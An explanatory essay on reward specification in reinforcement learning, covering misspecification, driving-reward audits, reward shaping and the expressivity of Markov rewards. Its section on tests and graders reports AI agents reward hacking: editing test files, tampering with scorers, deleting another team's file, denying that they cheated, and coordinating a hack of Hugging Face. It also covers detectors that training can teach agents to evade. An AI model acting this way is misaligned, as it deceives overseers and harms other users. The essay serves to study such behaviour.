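# Reward specification problems in reinforcement learning and whether structured preference models address them

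## What a reward is and where its specification can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total of a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and companies that build large language models now use it to shape how those models answer. The agent's behaviour depends on what the designers choose to reward. Reward specification means choosing the reward so that an agent that maximises it also does what the designers want.

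Reward specification often goes wrong. A numerical reward can closely match the designers' goal in the cases they had in mind but differ from it in others. Many researchers have therefore proposed richer descriptions of what people want, such as several scores or a list of written criteria. Whether these help depends on what went wrong, and describing that requires some vocabulary.

### The agent, its reward and its return

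*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), gives a standard teaching example of a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. At each step the robot is in one of two states, battery high or battery low. It chooses an action, which can be searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, going back to base to recharge. It then receives a reward and moves to its next state. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. The rule that assigns these numbers is the reward function. The robot's rule for choosing actions, such as "search when high, recharge when low", is its policy.

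The textbook calls this kind of set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state. When these terms are applied to language models, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the policy is the model's way of producing responses.

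The agent's target is the return, a total that takes in future rewards as well as the next one. A robot with a long working life could pile up an infinite sum, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + ⋯

Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of +1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

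The discount factor γ is part of the specification, because changing it can change which behaviour earns the higher return. Suppose the robot starts with a high battery, finds a can on its first search and ends the step with the battery low. If it goes on searching, finds a second can and then breaks down, its rewards are 1, 1 and −3. With γ = 0.9, the return over the three steps is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−3) = −0.53. If it recharges at the second step and finds another can at the third, its rewards are 1, 0 and 1, and the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. With γ = 0.2, the two returns become 1.08 and 1.04, so the run that ends in a breakdown has the higher return, because the penalty for the breakdown comes two steps later and is multiplied by only 0.04.

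The designers also choose the size of each reward. The outcome of a search on a low battery is uncertain, so the robot maximises the expected return, which is the return averaged over possible outcomes. Suppose such a search yields one can, with a reward of 1, with probability β (beta) and otherwise ends in a breakdown, with a reward of −3. The expected reward for that step is β − 3(1 − β), which is above zero only if β is greater than 3/4. If the penalty were −1, β would only need to be greater than 1/2. Both versions rank a can above nothing and nothing above a breakdown, but they differ in how much risk they make worthwhile. A designer who chooses −3 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that avoiding one rescue is worth three cans.

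### One number as the goal

The general claim behind this approach is the reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) credits to Sutton (2004). It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives over time. Such a reward is called scalar because it is a single number rather than a list of numbers or a ranking.

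Much of the appeal of numerical rewards is computational. The return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after, or Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. An algorithm can therefore work out how good a state is from how good its possible successors are, without listing whole futures. This technique is called dynamic programming. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that picks a definite action in each state, and that dynamic programming can find it. Any two expected returns can also be compared, because each is a single number.

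Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a language for stating goals, in which a reward of 7 has meaning only if it helps to rank one policy above another. They suggest that the field arguably chose its rules for adding up rewards to keep the computation straightforward. However, the constrained and risk-sensitive objectives in their comparison also allow dynamic programming, and they can express goals that scalar Markov reward cannot.

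Researchers disagree about how widely the hypothesis applies. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that maximising reward is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, and they hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums cannot achieve some trade-offs, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority among objectives. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. Even if the hypothesis were fully proven, it would show only that a suitable reward exists, not how to find it.

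### Why every reward is a proxy

No one has written down everything the office robot should do. In such cases, researchers distinguish what the designers want (the true objective) from the number the agent optimises (the proxy reward). Misspecification is any mismatch between the true objective and either the proxy reward or the assumptions used to learn it.

Economists found the same problem in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their analysis to rewards. A contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party meant it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Contracts have such gaps because drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, foresight takes effort, and some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify. Reward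 designers face similar problems. They overlook side effects, they limit engineering effort, and some of what they want is beyond any known learning method. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Human contracts mostly work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms, but a reward function has no such support unless someone builds it.

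A reward learned from data can still differ from the true objective, as a hand-written one can. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses one formal model for both cases. The designer sends the agent a k-bit message about the true objective, such as a piece of code or a set of human choices between alternatives, and the agent builds its proxy for that objective from the message alone. The proxy can therefore carry at most k bits about the true objective. If describing what people want takes far more than k bits, the proxy has to be wrong about something.

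Some errors in a reward are harmless, since doubling all the robot's rewards, for example, changes none of its decisions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, therefore count a reward as misspecified only when it does not rank the possible outputs in the same order as the true objective. This test suits a choice among finished answers but is too lenient when outcomes depend on chance. The penalties of −3 and −1 rank the robot's outcomes identically, yet they make different behaviour optimal when its battery is low.

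### Five ways to fail

Reward misspecification has five causes: omission, form, inference, pooling and optimisation. A remedy for one may do nothing for another.

*Omission* means that something people value is missing from the reward. The can-collecting robot earns points for cans and loses points for breakdowns, but it loses none for taking a short cut that knocks over a visitor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model omission in a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put only the first two into the reward, because well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. Attention and screen space are limited, so any used for diversity or well-being can't be used to raise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if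 optimisation in such a model settles, every attribute left out of the reward ends up at its minimum.

A failure of *form* occurs when no reward in the chosen format could express the goal. If the office wants the robot to search at most twice a day, a Markov reward over the two battery levels cannot express the rule, because the battery level does not record how many times the robot has already searched. Adding a counter to the state would fix this. A more fundamental difficulty comes from the philosophical view, discussed by Abel and colleagues, that some values, such as happiness and justice, are not comparable with each other, whereas a reward function forces a comparison between every pair of outcomes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments.

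A failure of *inference* occurs when designers learn the reward from what people do or choose, and misread that evidence. For example, an office worker who politely thanks the robot whatever it brings will look satisfied even when it brings the wrong thing. Any method that learns from choices needs an assumption about how choices relate to wants. For language models, the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists assumptions that researchers have found to be wrong, including some about how people experience regret and how they act when trying to teach. More data of the same kind may not help, because an irrational agent's behaviour does not by itself reveal its preferences.

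*Pooling* fails when designers merge different people's wishes badly. Suppose half the staff would give the robot +1 for working at midday and the other half −1. The average is zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer either option, even though everyone on the staff does. *Institutional AI* argues that where preferences conflict, no single reward function can suit every group. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on welfare economics to argue that individual satisfactions do not add up to a coherent social goal until someone makes a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that this judgement will go against somebody.

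The last failure, *optimisation*, happens when training exploits the errors that remain. A robot that earns +1 each time its gripper closes on a can may earn the most by repeatedly lifting and dropping the same can. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small numerical example in which an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. On a scale from 0 to 1, people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. The proxy matches these values exactly for the first three settings but gives the crash 1.0, so an agent that maximises the proxy always causes the crash.

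Omission, form, inference and pooling introduce errors into a reward, and the harm those errors do depends largely on how strongly an agent optimises the reward. Under the conditions that Marklund and colleagues study, random or simple behaviour is safe even when the proxy reward is flawed, but an agent competent enough to reach the extreme outcomes that the proxy wrongly favours causes catastrophe.

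### What a structured preference model is

A structured preference model is any representation of what people want that keeps more information than a single overall score. Some models score each objective separately, and others grade an output against written criteria. General preference models predict the winner of each pairwise comparison directly, so they can record that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. Models of disagreement represent a distribution over people instead of an average person. Models of incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked.

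Some researchers expect such structure to help considerably. Wang and colleagues attribute much reward hacking to compressing many-dimensional human aims into a single score, which assigns the same value to outputs that people would tell apart, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. They argue that splitting the reward into several signals and spelling out the criteria systematically narrows the loopholes. They do not expect this to be sufficient, because they also attribute reward hacking to the strength of optimisation and to the way a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other during training. Vamplew and colleagues argue for such structure on safety grounds, saying that building highly general AI around a scalar reward greatly raises the likelihood of harmful outcomes.

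Others expect the problem to reappear elsewhere. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes policies that satisfy the wording of a criterion but defeat its purpose, for example by meeting a demand for completeness with long answers of little substance. *Institutional AI* identifies a later bottleneck in Constitutional AI, a method that trains a language model with the help of written principles. The principles may be many and varied, but training still converts them into one score per response, which brings back the limits of a single number. Cross and colleagues doubt that even a full list of what people value would be enough protection. They identify a condition under which a proxy can respond to every attribute people care about and still lead to catastrophe when an agent optimises it hard. Their result shows that such proxies can exist, but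 not how often training would produce one.

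## Writing a reward by hand and checking it

The most direct way to specify a reward is to write it as a formula. Designers usually pick measurable features of the task, such as distance travelled or number of collisions, and set the reward at each step to a weighted sum of them. They then train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the weights or the features, and retrain until the behaviour looks right. When Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

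OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure of a simple reward, in which researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

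This example combines two of the five failures, since the score omitted finishing the race and the agent learned to exploit the omission. A less capable agent that couldn't time its circles might have picked up targets along the course and looked as if it were racing. The problem was easy to see, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. The same idea is behind methods that learn rewards from people's comparisons. Other flaws are harder to spot by watching the agent, so some researchers check the reward function itself.

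### Eight checks on driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They included every such publication they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues. They studied ten closely. Only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end a trip, so they got the missing details by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight checks.

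| Check | What the designer looks for | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving instead of its results, with no guarantee that they are harmless | a flaw |
| Preference order | Two trips that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | a flaw |
| Indifference point | A risk that earns a higher return than doing nothing, though people would refuse it | a flaw |
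| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that earns more than the same trip without it | a flaw |
| Missing attribute | A result that people care about and the reward leaves out | a warning |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that count the same result, such as collisions and repair costs | a warning |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned to make one learning algorithm perform well | a warning |
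| Incomplete description | A paper that leaves out part of the specification | a warning |

The preference-order check needs only arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crashing car the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

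The reward that came with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre travelled and 0.05 points for each extra km/h of speed. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes at the halfway point at 60 km/h earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 points for the crash damage, so its return is about 501, compared with 0 for the parked car. Each term rewards or penalises the right thing, but the weight on damage is too small to matter.

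### How much risk a reward makes worthwhile

As with the office robot's breakdown penalty, a driving reward can rank every outcome correctly and still encourage reckless behaviour.

Suppose a parked car earns 0 points, a completed trip earns 100, and a trip that ends in a crash earns 50 − X, where the 50 is for the distance covered and X is the crash penalty. If a trip ends in a crash with probability q, the expected return from driving is

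100(1 − q) + (50 − X)q = 100 − (50 + X)q

Driving beats staying parked until the crash probability q passes 100/(50 + X). With X = 20 this limit is about 1.43, which is higher than any probability, so even a car that always crashes beats a parked one, with 30 points against 0. Raising X to 150 lowers the limit to one crash in two trips. For driving to be worthwhile only when the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 5,000, X must be 499,950, about 5,000 times the reward for a completed trip. A designer who picks round numbers by feel is unlikely to choose a penalty that large.

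The indifference point is the crash probability at which driving and parking return the same reward on average. Knox and colleagues calculated it for the two rewards that had passed the preference-order check. One was used to train a car to cross a road junction. It gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and returns 0.8, while waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1 and a crash halfway across returns −10.1. Under this reward, crossing beats waiting unless the car crashes in more than about 16.5% of attempts, or roughly one in six.

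To compare the rewards with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points into kilometres per collision. The junction reward favours driving with a collision every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine rewards favours it with a collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the rate they estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

These figures are rough, because the estimate for drunk teenagers multiplies an ordinary crash rate by 37 and the returns depend on assumed speeds and route lengths. Collisions per kilometre is also a harsh measure for a manoeuvre that covers only 20 metres, since junctions are more dangerous than open road. But no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap, and one crash in six crossings is unacceptable by any measure.

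A designer could defend a low crash penalty by arguing that it helps the agent learn. A new agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it would correctly learn to stay parked and would never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and propose starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward would still describe acceptable driving. The papers they reviewed date from 2020 or earlier and describe research projects, so the audit is evidence about how researchers wrote rewards, not about the cars now on the road.

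A designer has to define the features as well as set their weights, and even an obvious feature can be hard to define. Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for progress and began with the fraction of the route completed. Under that term, a taxi that always drops its passengers exactly halfway scores the same, on average, as one that cancels half its trips and completes the others. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. Features also come in different units, such as minutes, fines and injuries, with no agreed way to convert between them. One proposal is to convert everything to money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger, a fatal crash would weigh 580,000 times as much as a completed trip, which is far from the weights that the driving papers used.

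### Reward shaping

Many of the driving reward functions rewarded things other than results. A car that is rewarded only when it arrives may drive for thousands of steps without any sign of whether it is doing well, so designers add smaller rewards along the way to speed up learning. This is called reward shaping, and the agent receives the true reward plus the shaping reward.

Shaping can leave the best policy unchanged, a result that Booth and colleagues credit to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). In the standard method, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

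F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the bonuses are added over a whole run, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Without discounting (γ = 1), a run through the states s₀, s₁ and s₂ collects Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which add up to Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. With discounting, the terms cancel in the same way because the γ in the formula matches the discount on the next bonus. The bonuses therefore change the return of all policies that start from the same state by the same amount, so the ranking of those policies doesn't change.

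An improvised bonus usually lacks this property. Suppose a car has to travel from A through B to a destination worth 10 points, and the designer adds 1 point for every move from A to B. A car that completes the trip earns 11 points, but one that shuttles between A and B for 40 moves earns 20, so the best policy is never to arrive. If the designer instead assigns potentials of 0 to A, 1 to B and 0 to the destination, with no discounting, each move from B back to A subtracts the point gained by moving from A to B. Shuttling then never earns more than 1 point in total, and completing the trip earns 1 − 1 + 10 = 10.

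Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers used shaping. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, to keep the wheel straight or to avoid changing lanes. These are often good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. Only one described a harmful effect. Its racing cars missed the fastest line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

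A penalty for fuel use also gives a car a reason not to accelerate out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that people do care about fuel costs, so trading fuel against other results can raise the overall value of a trip, and with correct weights a collision would far outweigh the fuel. Lane-keeping is different because nobody values it for its own sake. An agent that gains lane-keeping points at the expense of safety makes the trip worse with no benefit in exchange.

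Potential-based shaping avoids the errors that shaping would otherwise add, but it preserves every error in the original reward. If the original reward leaves out passenger comfort or sets the crash penalty too low, the shaped reward leads to the same bad policy, perhaps sooner.

### What trial and error does to a reward

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error. Booth and colleagues studied the effects of this practice in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of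 hungry or not and thirsty or not. The plain version gives 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. A correlation close to 1 would mean that the ranking barely depended on the setting, but the correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function did five to ten times better with a discount factor of 0.8 than with 0.99. Some change in the rankings is expected when the discount factor changes, because it affects which behaviour is best. The learning rate controls only how far the agent adjusts its estimates after each experience, yet changing it gave a correlation of just 0.11. A smaller test of 107 reward functions on four algorithms gave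 correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. The participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. On average they tried about four reward functions.

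More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward under which the best policy did not do the task. Many of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. Almost everyone (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned without it. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward to the algorithm and settings they were using. A reward counted as overfitted if any of the participant's earlier rewards did much better than it on any of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 on one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031. Because a single better result was enough, 68% is probably towards the high end of what a reasonable definition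 would give.

The invalid rewards had a common cause. Most participants (83%) scored each situation by how good they thought it was. One of them gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, which seemed best, −1 to being hungry and thirsty, which seemed worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, which seemed fairly good. But an agent adds up its rewards over time, so the best policy under these numbers was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at most steps, instead of making the long walk to the food. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

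The study covers one toy task whose true objective was known exactly, which is rare outside a laboratory. Still, it is discouraging that trained people failed so often when they had only four numbers to choose.

One response is to treat a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than as a complete statement of the goal. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent infers which true objectives could have led someone to write that reward for those situations, and behaves cautiously in new ones where those objectives conflict. The rewards that worked only for adjacent corners are consistent with this view. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, and warns that the measure can mislead if the person's stated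 preferences do not reflect what they believe.

### Tests and automatic graders

When developers train language models to write software, they often replace the weighted formula with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the model's code and check the results. In the simplest arrangement, the model earns 1 point if every test passes and 0 otherwise. People write the tests, or at least decide what they must cover. Passing them is a proxy for working code, just as points were a proxy for winning the boat race. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully so that models do not settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

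Tests, like any other reward, can fail because they leave something out. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program that stores the three sorted answers will pass. Unlike the simulated cars, a coding agent often works on the same computer as its grader, so it may also be able to change the grader. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could store the answers or edit the test files, and observed commercial coding agents cheating. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) point out that when success is a single test score, an agent can raise that score by tampering with the evaluation instead of improving its work.

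How often agents cheat varies greatly between current models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The table lists some of the models and the average share of runs in which each cheated.

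| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Faisal reports large margins of error, with the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 between 1.2% and 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating on tasks like these.

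Other measurements give different figures, partly because they count different things. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 somewhat older models on tasks with natural shortcuts and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects several higher rates. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard coding benchmark and judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful runs. Gray Swan's figure is a share of all runs, whereas Cursor's is a share of successful runs, which is higher whenever cheating makes success possible. Rogero also reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

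Cheating distorts scores as well as behaviour. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents under evaluation coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

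Telling a model not to cheat only partly prevents cheating. In the strictest instructions, Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. These instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and an instruction against cheating made four models cheat more. The methods also changed, from searching the web for answers to probing the system that ran the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can count how often agents use them. This makes it possible to test whether a warning also prevents cheats that it does not mention.

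Designers can also repair the tests. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew up a checklist from eight flaws that recur in tests of AI agents, much as Knox and colleagues had done for driving rewards. But a designer who repairs tests by trial and error has to notice the cheating first. This seems manageable in short programming tasks, since Lynch and Rosenfeld found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases. Cheating is much harder to detect in long tasks. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes 169 records of AI research agents at work, averaging 264 commands each, in which typically a single command was the cheat. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 at locating the cheating commands, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

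Adding a penalty for detected cheating to the reward means the agent is also trained against the detector. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that such a penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. They propose confining what the model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and deleting that set after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheats that the detector had missed, but they tested it only on small models with simple detectors.

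## Checking whether a single reward can express the goal

Adjusting the weights in a reward is worthwhile only if some choice of weights would express the goal. For some goals no choice does, and this is the failure of form. Researchers have worked out which kinds of goal a Markov reward can express. In a small environment that the designer knows completely, a computer can check before training whether a Markov reward can express a particular goal.

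### Two rooms and two jobs

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues considered policies that assign one action to each state of a known environment, and imagined a designer who sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They asked whether some Markov reward gives every acceptable policy the same expected return from the starting state and every unacceptable policy a lower one. They proved that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward exists.

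For example, suppose a robot rides a shuttle that alternates between a kitchen and a print room, whatever the robot does. It starts in the kitchen, and at each stop it either cleans (C) or restocks (R). The office staff want one room cleaned and the other restocked, and do not mind which is which. The state is the room the robot is in. Two letters name each policy, with the kitchen job first, so CR and RC are acceptable and CC and RR are not.

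Let k(C) and k(R) be the rewards for the two jobs in the kitchen, and p(C) and p(R) the rewards for them in the print room. A robot that does job i in the kitchen and job j in the print room has the return

V(ij) = k(i)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ⋯) + p(j)(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + ⋯)

Call the kitchen part K(i) and the print room part P(j), so that V(ij) = K(i) + P(j). Adding up the returns of the two acceptable policies gives

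V(CR) + V(RC) = K(C) + P(R) + K(R) + P(C) = V(CC) + V(RR)

If CR had a higher return than CC, and RC a higher return than RR, the left-hand side would be larger than the right-hand side. The two sides are equal, so no choice of rewards ranks both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. The argument holds for every discount factor. Making the reward also depend on the next room would not help, because the next room is always the other one.

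The proof works because each room adds a separate amount to the return, whereas the office's goal depends on how the two jobs relate. Abel and colleagues describe a similar problem on a grid, where the goal is to keep moving in one direction, whichever it is.

A single reward can express the goal if the state records the robot's previous job as well as the room. The first job earns 0, and each later job earns 1 if it differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise. A robot that always alternates therefore earns 1 at every step after the first, for a return of γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ = 0.9. Any repeated job lowers the return. The robot can alternate starting with cleaning (CR) or with restocking (RC), so the optimal behaviours are exactly the acceptable ones.

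Adding memory to the state gives the agent more states to learn about. Remembering one job turns two states into five, and remembering the last ten jobs takes more than 2,000. For a language model, the state usually includes the whole conversation so far, so a Markov reward can already depend on earlier parts of it.

The designer could also avoid the problem by picking one acceptable policy and making it optimal. A reward of 1 for cleaning the kitchen and 1 for restocking the print room makes CR the best policy, with 2 points per round trip if we ignore discounting. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that a Markov reward can make any single policy of this kind optimal. However, CC and RR then earn 1 point per round trip and RC earns 0, so RC ranks below both unacceptable policies even though it is acceptable. This is harmless if training finds the best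 policy, but in complex environments it often doesn't. Skalse and Abate therefore hold that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly.

### A test for whether a reward exists

For goals stated as sets of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the number of times the policy is expected to collect that reward, with later occasions discounted. A program can calculate these weights from a model of the environment.

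The rewards are the unknowns. "CR and RC have equal returns" becomes a linear equation, and "CC falls short of CR by at least ε (epsilon)" becomes a linear inequality. Finding the rewards that make ε as large as possible is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the program has found a suitable reward, and otherwise none exists. In the two-room example it is zero, so no reward is suitable. The program only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from them in a single state, rather than compare every pair of policies.

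The test's running time is polynomial in the size of its input, but that input includes an exact model of the environment and the list of acceptable policies, which can be very long. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion policies to sort. The answer also may not carry over to other environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both.

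To see how common inexpressible goals are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the problem is not limited to contrived cases, but they are weak evidence of how often it affects goals people actually have. The problem also does not arise in every environment. Abel and Ho informally summarize the theorem as applying to any finite environment, which is too strong, since with one state and two actions a reward can single out either action or accept both.

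Rewards can express more goals under a looser definition, in which acceptable policies only have to score higher than unacceptable ones and don't have to match each other. Suppose the office wants at least one room cleaned, so that CC, CR and RC are all acceptable. No reward can give these three the same return and RR a lower one, because the equation above would make RR's return equal to theirs. Under the looser definition, a reward of 1 for each cleaning is enough. In the experiments, rewards could express clearly more of the random sets under this definition.

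Abel and colleagues also trained agents on a reward the algorithm produced. The agents moved through a grid with a goal square and a fire, slipping sideways on 35% of their moves. The researchers chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, both policies steer at right angles to the direction of travel and rely on slips to make progress. Agents trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of these policies. Agents trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned slightly different behaviour. The constructed reward worked well here partly because it already contained so much information about the answer.

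### What preferences must look like

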